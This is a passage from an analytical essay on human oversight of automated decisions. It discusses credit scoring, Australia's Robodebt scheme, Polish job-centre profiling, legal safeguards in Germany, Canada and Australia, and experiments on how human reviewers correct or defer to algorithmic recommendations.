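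The argument from consistency is stronger. Software gives the same answer to the same file every time, while two underwriters may disagree or favour people who resemble them. In 2002 Susan Wharton Gates, Vanessa Perry and Peter Zorn reported that automated mortgage underwriting predicted defaults more accurately than human underwriters and approved more applicants, especially from groups that lenders had served badly. They worked at the mortgage company Freddie Mac, which sold one such system and so had an interest in the result. Still, the finding is evidence against assuming that a human reader would be kinder.

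Consistent scoring is less valuable when the credit file is wrong. In a study published in 2013, the US Federal Trade Commission helped 1,001 people check their credit reports. About a quarter found a possible mistake that could matter, and roughly one in 20 moved to a better risk category after a correction. German files may be more or less accurate. In spring 2026, Germany's consumer organisations collected reports from people whose SCHUFA scores had dropped although their finances had not changed, and who got no concrete explanation when they asked. One man could get the length of time at his address corrected only by paying for an official certificate. The organisations did not try to measure how common such cases are.

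Rerunning the software on an incorrect credit file will produce the same wrong score. A person can notice that the phone bill has a different date of birth on it, or call the phone company. This works only if the reviewer checks more than what is on the screen. Correcting the agency's file would be even better, because other lenders use it too.

A credit score can also omit relevant facts even when the recorded data are correct. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) include empathy, meaning attention to someone's circumstances, among the reasons for human oversight. Their example is a teacher who learns that a failing student is caring for siblings. A loan officer might similarly learn that an applicant missed payments during a divorce that is now over, or that her income fell only because she was on parental leave. These facts bear on whether she will repay, so considering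 them is both kind and part of an accurate assessment.

Lenders can answer that applicants tell such stories selectively, and that an underwriter who believes the most persuasive ones may lend to people who then cannot repay. This is a good reason to ask for evidence, such as a new employment contract or a letter from the employer, but a weaker reason to refuse to listen. Most people who want an answer within seconds are hoping for a yes, and the bank can still approve applications instantly while taking longer to refuse them.

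## Welfare and public administration: when checking is removed or becomes routine

Most decisions in public administration leave time for a person to read the file, so the need for speed seldom explains a lack of human control. A welfare office that suspects it overpaid someone four years ago, for example, can easily take another month to check. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government largely removed the staff who used to check each suspected debt. Polish job centres kept an adviser in charge of each case, but the advisers almost never disagreed with the software.

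### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Many Australians who receive income support also do some paid work. They report their earnings every fortnight to Centrelink, the government's benefits service, and their payment shrinks as they earn more. Between 2015 and 2019 the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, compared these reports with the income that employers had declared to the tax office, to find people who had reported too little. If the figures differed and the recipient did not explain why, the department spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in the period and worked out what it should have paid.

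Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, at A$2,000 a fortnight, and claims no benefit. She then loses her job and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight from January until the Australian tax year ends in June. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. If her employer gives the whole tax year as the period of employment, the software divides A$26,000 by 26 and uses A$1,000 as her earnings for every fortnight.

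| Period | Real income per fortnight | Income after averaging | Benefit paid | Benefit due after averaging | Debt per fortnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | None | None claimed | None |
| January to June | None | A$1,000 | A$500 | A$50 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights this comes to A$5,850, or A$6,435 with the 10 percent penalty that the department could add. She owes nothing, because the Social Security Act ties the benefit to what a person actually earns in each fortnight, so that it supports people in the weeks when they have no income.

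Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. Under the same rules, someone who earns A$200 in one fortnight and nothing in the next should lose A$50 of benefit in the first. After averaging, she appears to earn A$100 in both, which is too little to reduce the benefit. If she never reported the work, she would have been overpaid A$50, but the software would find no debt.

The method gives the right answer only when earnings are steady. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the official inquiry, explains on Austaxpolicy that students are especially unlikely to have steady earnings, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

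### Who had to find the evidence

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, found that the practice of comparing tax and benefit records predated the scheme. According to its overview, which *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces at length, staff had previously treated a mismatch as a reason to look at a file, and they picked about 20,000 files a year in which an overpayment seemed most likely. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply details.

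Under Robodebt, the department would raise a debt unless the recipient disproved the figure. The plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three tax years. When the online system was fully launched in September 2016, the department began sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files its staff had reviewed in a year.

Recipients often had no way to respond. Some needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep them for six months. Their employers might have closed, and some people had moved and never received the letter. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would use the website. Only about 40 percent of recipients had made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the department had good reason to expect that most people would not answer.

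Those who did answer could make things worse for themselves by confirming what the employer had declared, as the website asked them to do. Many confirmed it because the yearly total was correct, and nobody warned them that the department might then average it. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those in the online scheme.

The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. The savings depended on involving staff as little as possible. Officials chose to leave recipients without a person to talk to, although the timing of the decisions did not require it.

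### Five years of warnings

In 2014, before the scheme began, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had its own lawyers review averaging, and they advised that it was doubtful.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | In-house lawyers doubt that averaging is consistent with the law | The proposal that goes to Cabinet in March 2015 omits averaging and says that no new law is needed |
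| Around New Year 2017 | Newspapers and welfare groups describe debts that are plainly wrong | Ministers defend the scheme |
| By mid-2018 | Tribunal members cancel debts because averaging alone proves nothing | The department corrects those cases and otherwise ignores the rulings |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice rejects averaging | Nobody asks for a final version |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, finds that averaging alone cannot establish a debt | In November the government stops raising debts on that basis |

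The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, could have stopped the scheme early. Instead he reported in April 2017 that its rules reflected the law, and ministers cited his report for the next two years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on six people referred by the royal commission, found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet submission. It cleared the other four people of corrupt conduct. The Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer either official to prosecutors because it lacked enough evidence admissible in a criminal court.

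The failure in 2017 affected many people. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) reports about 220,000 reviews in the first online phase and about 929,000 in the two phases that followed, so roughly four in five of these reviews came after the faults were public.

In May 2020 the government promised to refund everyone who had repaid a debt based on averaging. It returned A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. Later that year it agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation to settle a class action. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* reports that the claimants went back to court after the royal commission uncovered new evidence. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

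SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that a judge approved the second settlement on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people will receive an average of A$3,800 each. In September the government announced a law to exempt the payments from tax and income tests, and AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that they are due by the end of 2026. Money cannot repair all the harm, as the inquiry linked at least three suicides to the scheme.

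### Would checking each notice have helped?

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the lawyer Raymond Sun, who summed up the royal commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop." Whether that would have helped depends on what the human did. An employee checking the notice in the example above would have confirmed that A$26,000 divided by 26 is A$1,000, and that someone with that income should receive A$50. She would have found no mistake and approved a debt that had no basis in law.

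The department tried something close to this. In 2015, before the website was ready, staff ran a manual version of the scheme, and they also relied on the tax office's figure when a recipient did not respond. In 2023 the Ombudsman reported that Centrelink had for many years used another unlawful method besides averaging, called income apportionment. When a payslip covered parts of two Centrelink fortnights, the agency spread the pay evenly across the days. Employees handled case after case this way, and the practice continued.

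A reviewer who looked for evidence would have prevented most of the false debts. An officer who obtained the woman's payslips would have seen that she stopped working in December. But looking for evidence in each case amounts to replacing the rule. The scheme was cheap because the department did not do that work, which would have required more than 1,000 full-time employees at two hours a file and 20,000 files a week.

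If officials had taken 200 cases from the pilot, collected the payslips and compared real fortnightly earnings with the averages, they would very probably have found the fault within weeks, without reading every file. The royal commission found that the department launched the online system without properly evaluating the pilot.

The EDPS says that employees formally reviewed Robodebt notices but approved them without proper checks because managers wanted a high volume. The royal commission instead describes a scheme that officials designed to run with as little staff involvement as possible. Its account is more reliable, because it had the departments' documents and questioned the officials under oath. In either version, the people who issued the notices could not have changed the rule. Ministers could have, but the proposal Cabinet relied on did not mention averaging. The tracing condition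 requires someone who understands a system and answers for it, but some of the officials who understood Robodebt withheld what they knew from the people who had to approve or investigate it.

### Poland: advisers who could say no

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories, based on personal data and an interview. The first was for people who mainly needed help finding vacancies. People in the second could get the widest range of support, such as training. The third was for people the software rated hardest to place, who often received very little support.

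Advisers changed the category in about 0.6 percent of cases, according to labour ministry figures published in 2015 by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. That figure alone does not prove that the advisers were failing, but it would be surprising if a short questionnaire had correctly judged the prospects of more than 99 percent of job seekers. Advisers may also have disagreed more often than the figure shows, since they could enter a doubtful answer in the way most likely to produce the category they wanted.

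The EDPS attributes the low rate to working conditions. Advisers had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidance on when to overrule the software. The way the software presented its results made it hard to judge whether a category suited the person. Some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

Agreeing with the software was easier for advisers, because they expected to have to explain a change, while accepting a bad category carried almost no risk for them. A job centre could make the two choices more equal by asking for a short reason in both cases. But advisers would also need fewer clients, because with the same workload they would soon have a stock phrase for agreeing.

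In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the scope of the data used for profiling had to be set by statute, not by a ministry's regulation. The government abolished the system the following year, for reasons that had little to do with individual overrides.

### Discretion, reasons and appeal

Someone refused by a bank can try another bank, but someone who disagrees with the welfare office has no other authority to apply to. Public authorities also have only the powers the law gives them, and they can take money from people who never agreed to deal with them. For these reasons, public law has long required officials to do more than reach correct results on average.

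*Discretion* is the power to choose between lawful outcomes according to the circumstances. Australia's welfare department, for example, can waive a debt if special circumstances make that desirable. Parliament left the phrase open because nobody can list every such circumstance beforehand. An official with this power must be willing to consider unusual cases, and courts can overturn her decision if she applied a fixed policy without considering whether the case was unusual. Software that waived debts only for people with an illness on a set list would make the same mistake every time. A trained model could predict how officials would probably decide, but a prediction based on earlier cases may leave out the fact that makes a new case different.

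When an authority gives reasons for a decision, the person affected can see whether it has stayed within the law. Robodebt notices did not explain the calculation. If the department had told the woman in the example that it assumed she earned A$1,000 a fortnight between January and June, she would have known at once what was wrong.

An appeal can correct the rule as well as the single decision if someone applies the ruling to similar cases. Nobody did this in Robodebt. The first level of the tribunal did not publish its decisions, so later claimants could not cite them. The department could have appealed to the higher level to settle the legal question, but chose not to. When one recipient went to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging.

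In *Human Control over Automation*, Koulu (2020) links these safeguards to the legitimacy of legal decisions. She cites the philosopher John Danaher, who holds that a legitimate procedure must allow people to take part in it and understand it. But she thinks that EU policy has trusted human oversight too much and given too little attention to research on its shortcomings. Robodebt and the Polish job centres support both points, because recipients needed a person who would listen to them, and the presence of an adviser did not guarantee this.

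### Germany: no discretion, no objection

Germany added section 35a to its Administrative Procedure Act in 2017. It lets an authority issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a *margin of judgement*. A margin of judgement is some freedom in deciding whether the facts meet a vague legal standard, such as suitability for a post.

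Under the first condition, lawmakers must consider automation before an authority introduces it. The second bars software from making decisions that legally call for someone to weigh the circumstances. Neither depends on how much harm a mistake would do, so an official must decide on a small grant that involves discretion, but software could charge a fixed fee without an official even if the fee were ruinous.

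Section 35a might not have stopped Robodebt. Working out a benefit from a person's fortnightly income involves no discretion, and Australian law already allowed computers to make social security decisions. The department's error was to use an average as evidence of what a person had actually earned. Another German rule addresses this more directly by requiring authorities to investigate the facts themselves. They can ask people for information, but they generally can't invent a figure and make the citizen disprove it.

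Social benefits are governed by Section 31a in Book X of Germany's Social Code, which is looser than Section 35a. An authority may fully automate a decision unless the individual case gives reason for an official to handle it. The authority must also consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automatic process would miss. This could work well for a claimant who writes that she stopped working in December, as long as the form has space for this and the software passes her note to an official.

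### Canada: more involvement for greater impact

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019, with revisions in 2023 and 2025. Departments complete a questionnaire that places each system on one of four impact levels. Level I covers decisions with small, easily reversed effects, and level IV covers those with very serious, permanent effects. The system may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

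The directive can cover harmful decisions that involve no discretion, which section 35a would leave to the software. It also applies to systems that only assist an official. Departments must consult their lawyers from the start, publish the impact assessment and tell people how to challenge a decision.

Much depends on how honestly a department fills in the questionnaire. A wrong debt of a few thousand dollars may look moderate and reversible, since the state can pay the money back, but someone with no savings may go without food in the meantime. Officials willing to hide averaging from Cabinet might also have chosen answers that led to a lower level, though publication would have given outsiders a chance to object.

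Even at level III, a department's reviewers might act like the Polish advisers, who made the final decision but nearly always confirmed the software's. The directive requires training, which would have helped the advisers, but a rule about who decides cannot by itself reduce a caseload. Claimants may also find the directive harder to enforce because it is government policy, not an act of parliament.

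### Australia: reforms in pieces

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions. Under this framework, people would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain in plain language how the automation works, and independent experts would be able to examine the rules and algorithms. The commission also recommended a body with the power to audit such systems. Opening the rules to experts would probably have been the most effective of these measures against Robodebt, because any welfare lawyer could have spotted the averaging.

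The government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle, in November 2023. Nearly three years later, the framework was still at an early stage. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the government had made the Attorney-General responsible for developing it. In October 2025, the Information Commissioner reviewed the websites of 23 agencies that the law allows to automate decisions. Mondaq's *Automated decision‑making and public reporting* reports that only 17 percent disclosed in their official publication pages that they automated decisions, and none had published a policy on it.

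A more definite duty begins on 10 December 2026, when privacy policies must describe automated decisions that could significantly affect people, according to Mondaq's *Decisions In The Dark No More*. Like the EU's consumer credit rules, the duty still applies if an employee confirms the result, because it also covers software that does something "substantially and directly related" to a decision. A privacy policy will name the kinds of decisions and data, but it need not show the formula. A reader of such a policy in 2016 might have learned that the department used tax records without learning about the averaging.

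Australia has repeated part of the problem in aged care. Since November 2025, human assessors have had to enter their findings into a tool that sets a person's level of support. In many cases the tool gave a lower level to people whose health had got worse, and its designers had given the assessors no way to override it. By the time iTnews reported on the tool in mid-2026, the health department had received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate had passed a bill to restore the assessors' judgement, but the lower house had not. Because these assessors meet the person and know the facts, they are better placed to correct a mistake than almost anyone else in this section.

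Australian politicians also disagree about discretion. In a 2026 bill on disability insurance, the government proposed to let computers make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising a discretion. This is nearly the opposite of section 35a. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, objected that the change would make wrong decisions harder to review. In September 2026, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill that would generally bar agencies from automating discretionary judgements (OPAX, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, 2026). Private members' bills like hers rarely become law without the government's support.

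| Country | Main test | When a person must decide | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a | Legal permission, and no discretion or margin of judgement | Whenever either condition is not met | Statute |
| Canada | Impact level | At levels III and IV | Government policy |
| Australia | No general test yet | Depends on the law for each programme | Separate statutes, with a framework in preparation |

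Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* argues that the Australian reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper causes of such failures. Carney once sat on the tribunal that cancelled Robodebt debts, and his criticism of averaging helped prompt the legal advice of 2018. A right to review would have helped some recipients, but a government that wanted the savings had already found ways to continue the scheme despite losing individual cases.

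### The case for automating benefits

Many benefit decisions involve only fixed rules and facts that the state already holds. Automating them has advantages for claimants. Someone who has just lost her income needs money quickly, and software can pay her while her claim would still be in an official's queue. Software also applies the same rule in every town, whereas a Polish job seeker's chance of an override depended partly on the local manager.

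Automation can also reach people who never apply. Policy in Practice, a British consultancy, estimated in 2024 that people in Britain were missing out on about £23 billion a year in benefits and other support. Some do not know that they qualify, and others give up on the forms. Since 2015, most parents of babies born in Austria have not had to apply for family allowance. The registry office passes the birth details to the tax office, whose software checks whether the family qualifies. If something is missing from the records, the tax office writes to the parents.

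The Austrian system and Robodebt both matched government records and wrote to people when the records were incomplete. In Austria, a missing answer delays a payment, which can hurt a poor family, but the state does not guess the missing information. In Robodebt, a missing answer led the department to assume an income and demand money. An authority can reasonably let software pay a benefit on good evidence but require an official to look for evidence before recovering money. An official's time costs more than software, but there are fewer recovery cases than payments, and some debts are too small to be worth pursuing.

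Automatic payments can create debts if the data are late or wrong. Australia has reduced that risk with better data. Since December 2020, recipients have reported their earnings when their employer pays them, and Centrelink can fill in much of the form from payroll records that employers send to the tax office. Recipients check the figure while the payslip is recent and can correct it before the payment goes out. For the woman who lost her job in December, those records would show no wages from January on.

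## What experiments show about human reviewers

A human reviewer improves a set of decisions only if she corrects more mistakes than she introduces. The rules on loans and benefits mostly assume that a reviewer with enough time and authority will do this. Researchers have tested that assumption on bankers, recruiters, police officers and radiologists. The results depend a good deal on whether the reviewer knows something the software doesn't.

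### When checking adds mistakes

Suppose a company's software makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 500 of them wrong. Ten reviewers check every decision in a seven-hour day, which gives them about 25 seconds a case. They catch 30 percent of the wrong decisions, or 150, which leaves 350. But they also overturn 2 percent of the 9,500 correct decisions, which adds 190 new errors. The total is then 540 wrong decisions, 40 more than without review.

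In general, let *e* be the share of decisions the software gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of correct decisions they wrongly overturn. Review reduces the number of errors when

*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

If the system gets 5 percent of decisions wrong (*e*) and reviewers correct 30 percent of those errors (*c*), review reduces the total number of errors only if reviewers wrongly override less than about 1.6 percent of the correct decisions (*f*). The limit is this low because reviewers see 19 correct decisions for every wrong one.

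| Change | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 190 | 540 |
| Reviewers catch 50 percent of errors | 250 | 190 | 440 |
| Reviewers overturn only 1 percent of correct decisions | 150 | 95 | 445 |
| They read only the 2,000 most doubtful cases, which contain 300 errors | 90 | 34 | 444 |
| They read those 2,000 and catch 60 percent of the errors there | 180 | 34 | 354 |
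| The software improves to 100 errors and review stays the same | 30 | 198 | 268 |

With 2,000 cases, each reviewer has about two minutes per file, so a higher catch rate is at least plausible. In the last row, better software makes the same reviewers more harmful, because they have fewer errors to find and more correct decisions to overturn by mistake.

These calculations treat all errors as equally bad. But the original arrangement is worth having if correcting a wrongful refusal does at least 1.3 times as much good as overturning a correct decision does harm. To make that argument, a company would need to know its own values of *c* and *f*, which few seem to measure.

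### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested people who hire and lend for a living. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) reports the experiment, and a conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes the method in detail.

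The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to serve as applicants whose real performance they would know. To simulate work, the participants spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. They then played a trust game that simulated borrowing. Each received a loan worth €4.30, which tripled in value, and could return as much or as little as they liked.

The team used these results to train models to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version left out gender and nationality, and was about 85 percent accurate in the lending task, compared with about 92 percent for the generic version. Both figures may be too high because the team did not test the models on a separate set of people.

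In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. 460 decided alone, 474 saw the fair system's grades and 477 saw the generic system's. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had actually done. The researchers told people with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants gave the advice little weight. Even when the system rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated one only about 55 percent of the time, barely more often than chance. They followed the fair system no more often than the discriminatory one. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either system, but participants who received advice earned no more than those who didn't.

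The advice still changed whom participants chose. Those who decided without it somewhat favoured women. With the fair system that preference disappeared, and with the generic system it became a preference for men. The generic system also led participants to discriminate against Italian applicants, while the fair one did not remove bias by nationality. Participants' stated preferences influenced their choices about equally in all three groups.

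The professionals disagreed with the software very often, but its influence still shifted each choice slightly in the same direction, which was enough to reverse the gender bias of the group as a whole. A company that took disagreement as a sign of independent judgement would have been falsely reassured by its override log.

The team also interviewed 13 of the participants. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. Interviews with 13 volunteers can't show how common this attitude is, but it fits the worry about reviewers who have the power to intervene but are trying to please someone else. The interviewees also complained that nobody tells them how their decisions turn out, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

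Reviewers in this experiment could only compare two columns of a table. They could not phone an applicant or ask for a payslip, the kind of check that would have caught the wrong phone bill in Munich or the false debts in Australia. The study is therefore strong evidence against relying on people who look at the software's inputs for a few seconds, but much weaker evidence about reviewers who can investigate.

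### Discretion in real lending

Lenders in one field experiment had information of their own. For *Machine plus man* (2020), Costello, Down and Mehta worked with Credit2B, which sells credit scores and recommended credit limits to trade creditors, firms that let business customers pay later for goods. The working version, *Machine + Man* (2019), has the most detailed figures and covers 428 such lenders and nearly 500,000 borrowers.

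In December 2018, half of the lenders, chosen at random, got an on-screen slider to raise or lower the recommended limit "to incorporate your expertise and private information". Over the next two months, payment defaults fell 13 percent more among lenders with the slider than among the rest. The gain came mainly from private companies without social media accounts, about which the model had the least information. For other borrowers, the extra discretion made no clear difference or did harm. When several lenders competed for the same customer, those with the slider took on worse risks, perhaps deliberately, since their sales orders also grew more.

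Two months is a short time to judge credit, and one author sat on the scoring company's advisory board. The experiment also compared more discretion with less, since lenders without the slider were not bound by the model. Before the experiment, the average loan already differed from the recommended limit by 62 percent.

The reason the slider helped is also in dispute. Sutherland, in *Technology is changing lending*, points out that lenders made the extra departures from the model mostly for newer clients. If private knowledge explained the gain, one would expect more of them for clients the lender had known for years. Costello and colleagues reply that lenders do most of their research on a customer at the start, when the model still has few payments to learn from. That is reasonable, but it rests on conversations with lenders, and the experiment did not test it.

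*Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment in car lending that compared a lender's human underwriters with an algorithm. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2 percent more profit and had default rates 6.8 percent lower. The underwriters and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, the underwriters did much worse, while the algorithm's performance hardly changed.

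This is awkward for banks that let software handle easy applications and send difficult ones to an employee. An employee can help when a case is difficult because relevant facts are missing from the file and the employee can find them. But if the difficulty is that many recorded facts interact, statistical models are good at handling it. Using records from a company that lends to small businesses, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* that loan officers added more profit to an AI's recommendations when decisions drew on soft information, which is hard to record in a database, and less when their own interests diverged from the lender's. The cases weren't randomly assigned, so this pattern is only suggestive, but it agrees with the slider experiment.

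The instructions officers receive may also matter. In a field experiment that Tian Lu of Arizona State University discusses in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers decided more accurately and more fairly when the researchers encouraged them to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically. Such encouragement is easy to give, but whether it would work elsewhere probably depends on whether officers have information that gives them grounds for doubt, since without it they can only guess which recommendations are wrong.

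A person can also make advice more persuasive without making it better. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, worked with a large European savings bank that gave some customers investment advice from an AI alone and others advice on which a human banker had the final say. The bankers did not make the advice worse, and customers followed the joint advice more readily, especially for risky investments, and were better off as a result. But a follow-up experiment suggested that customers trusted the joint advice because they found it more appealing with a person involved, not because they thought it more accurate. That added appeal is harmless when the advice is good, but with a faulty model it would have led more customers to follow bad advice.

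### When people give in to the machine

The Joint Research Centre's professionals resisted the software, whereas studies of automation bias often find that people rely too much on software. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some deliberately wrong. The least experienced readers graded about 80 percent correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. Experience helped, but the most experienced readers' accuracy still fell from 82 to 46 percent.

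Recruitment experiments have produced similar results. In a 2025 study by Kyra Wilson and colleagues, 528 people screened CVs with simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants did too, up to 90 percent of the time in some conditions. They were online volunteers, not recruiters, which may partly explain why they were so much more compliant than the professionals in Italy and Germany.

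Officials seem to fall somewhere in between. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments from the Netherlands in 2023, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants had to make a decision about an employee using a prediction and other evidence that conflicted with it. They were no more inclined to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. In one of the experiments with ordinary citizens, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the employee's ethnic group. The civil servants did not show this pattern, possibly because the study took place just after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm had contributed to discrimination. If so, the scandal's effect on them may wear off.

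In a smaller experiment with 124 Dutch police officers, Friso Selten and colleagues found that officers trusted and followed AI recommendations that agreed with what they already thought. Adding an explanation of the recommendation made no difference.

People tend to accept advice that they cannot easily check or that fits their expectations, and to reject advice that clashes with a view they already hold. Neither habit depends much on whether the advice is right. A reviewer with these habits will miss errors that look normal to her, which are often errors she would have made herself.

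### The 95 percent agreement in Spain

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. An officer fills in a form, and the software calculates a risk level that determines her protection. Officers check on her discreetly from time to time at the lowest levels, and may guard her home or track the aggressor at the highest.

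Officers can raise the score if they think the danger is greater. They keep the automatic result in 95 percent of cases, according to *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit by Eticas, a Spanish group that examines algorithms. Eticas concluded that the decision was in effect being left to an algorithm.

The figure is older and less certain than it seems. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) traces the same percentage to a 2014 study, and The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) notes that the auditors had only limited data because the ministry had not accepted their offer of an internal audit. Officials later gave about the same number to the New York Times, whose investigation appears in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). It is unclear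 how many separate measurements these reports are based on.

Even if the figure is exact, it cannot show that officers rubber-stamp the scores, because we would also need to know how often the software is wrong. In the invented company above, a perfect reviewer would also agree 95 percent of the time, and the ten reviewers who made things worse agreed in 96.6 percent of cases. Officers also supply the answers VioGén uses to calculate the score, so it already reflects some of their judgement. When unsure how to answer a question, a worried officer may choose the more serious answer and then have no reason to change the score. Polish job advisers could do much the same.

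It matters more which scores the officers left unchanged. The Star reports that about 8 percent of women rated at negligible risk and 14 percent of those rated at low risk reported further harm. In a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom police had assessed with VioGén, 55 of the victims had a negligible or low score. Low scores are therefore sometimes badly wrong, but these figures do not show that an officer could have told the 55 apart from the far larger number of women with the same scores who came to no harm.

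To find that out, researchers would have to give officers old cases with known outcomes and hide the scores from some of them. Comparing real cases in which officers did and didn't raise the score would mislead. A higher score brings protection, which may prevent an attack, so an override that prevented one would look unnecessary afterwards.

### Can an oversight rule do harm?

The legal scholars and policy researchers who know this evidence best are rather pessimistic about human oversight. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies and found that they rest on an untested belief that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He thinks the evidence suggests that people mostly can't.

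His more important argument is that requiring a human decision-maker can give a flawed system legitimacy and shift the blame to the person least able to fix it. For example, a government agency wants to use a risk score that critics call inaccurate or unfair, and it promises that an official will always make the final decision. The promise makes the score easier to approve because people expect the official to catch any faults. Without it, the agency would have had to defend the score itself. When the official misses a fault, the agency and the vendor can say that the decision was hers.

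Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review these claims before the agency could adopt the system.

This seems right about new systems, and Robodebt would have had trouble getting through such a process. It is less helpful to people whose cases are already in an existing system. If an agency removed its weak reviewers tomorrow and changed nothing else, claimants would lose the occasional corrections those reviewers make, and the software would be no better. Green's argument is a reason not to approve a bad system on the grounds that people will oversee it, but it is not a reason to remove the reviewers.

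In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) criticize a habit they call the MABA-MABA trap, after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A policymaker reads that software is consistent but inflexible and that people are flexible but inconsistent, and adds a person to the software in the hope of getting the strengths of both. The three disagree about how good algorithms are, and they take no side on whether people or software should decide.

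The authors warn that the mixture can as easily be "the worst of both worlds". In that case, the person slows the software down without improving its answers. Her biases make it inconsistent, and its pace leaves her no time to use the flexibility the agency hired her for. Her skills may also fade because she seldom makes a whole decision herself. The authors mention the two Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing at first blamed the pilots, but investigators found a flaw in the automatic flight control system. Boeing had misled the regulator about the system, so the pilots' training materials did not describe it adequately.

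In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results when people alone outperformed the AI, and to worsen results when the AI was better. Most of the experiments used laboratory tasks with fairly simple interfaces, so they show what happens by default, not the best that people and AI could do together.

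Error counts also leave out the other jobs a person might do. In addition to the roles Amoroso and Tamburrini gave the human controller, Crootof and colleagues list others, such as explaining the decision and deliberately slowing the process. A benefits officer who listens to a claimant may be worth her salary even if she doesn't lower the error rate, but the agency then needs another way to catch errors.

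### What has helped in tests

Telling people to be careful has done little. Judges in Wisconsin who receive an algorithmic risk score must also get a written warning about its limitations. Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača tested such warnings and found only limited effects. This is discouraging for the AI Act provision meant to keep overseers aware of automation bias.

A more promising method is to have reviewers commit to an answer before they see the software's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and similar interventions with 199 people in 2021. Participants relied less on wrong advice than those who saw the recommendation and an explanation straight away, but they liked these interfaces less, and people who enjoy thinking hard benefited most. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists in 2022. Those who first recorded a provisional diagnosis were less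 likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, though the extra step did not take them longer. Judging first makes people more independent, which helps only if their own judgement is good enough. In the example, it raises *c* but may also raise *f*.

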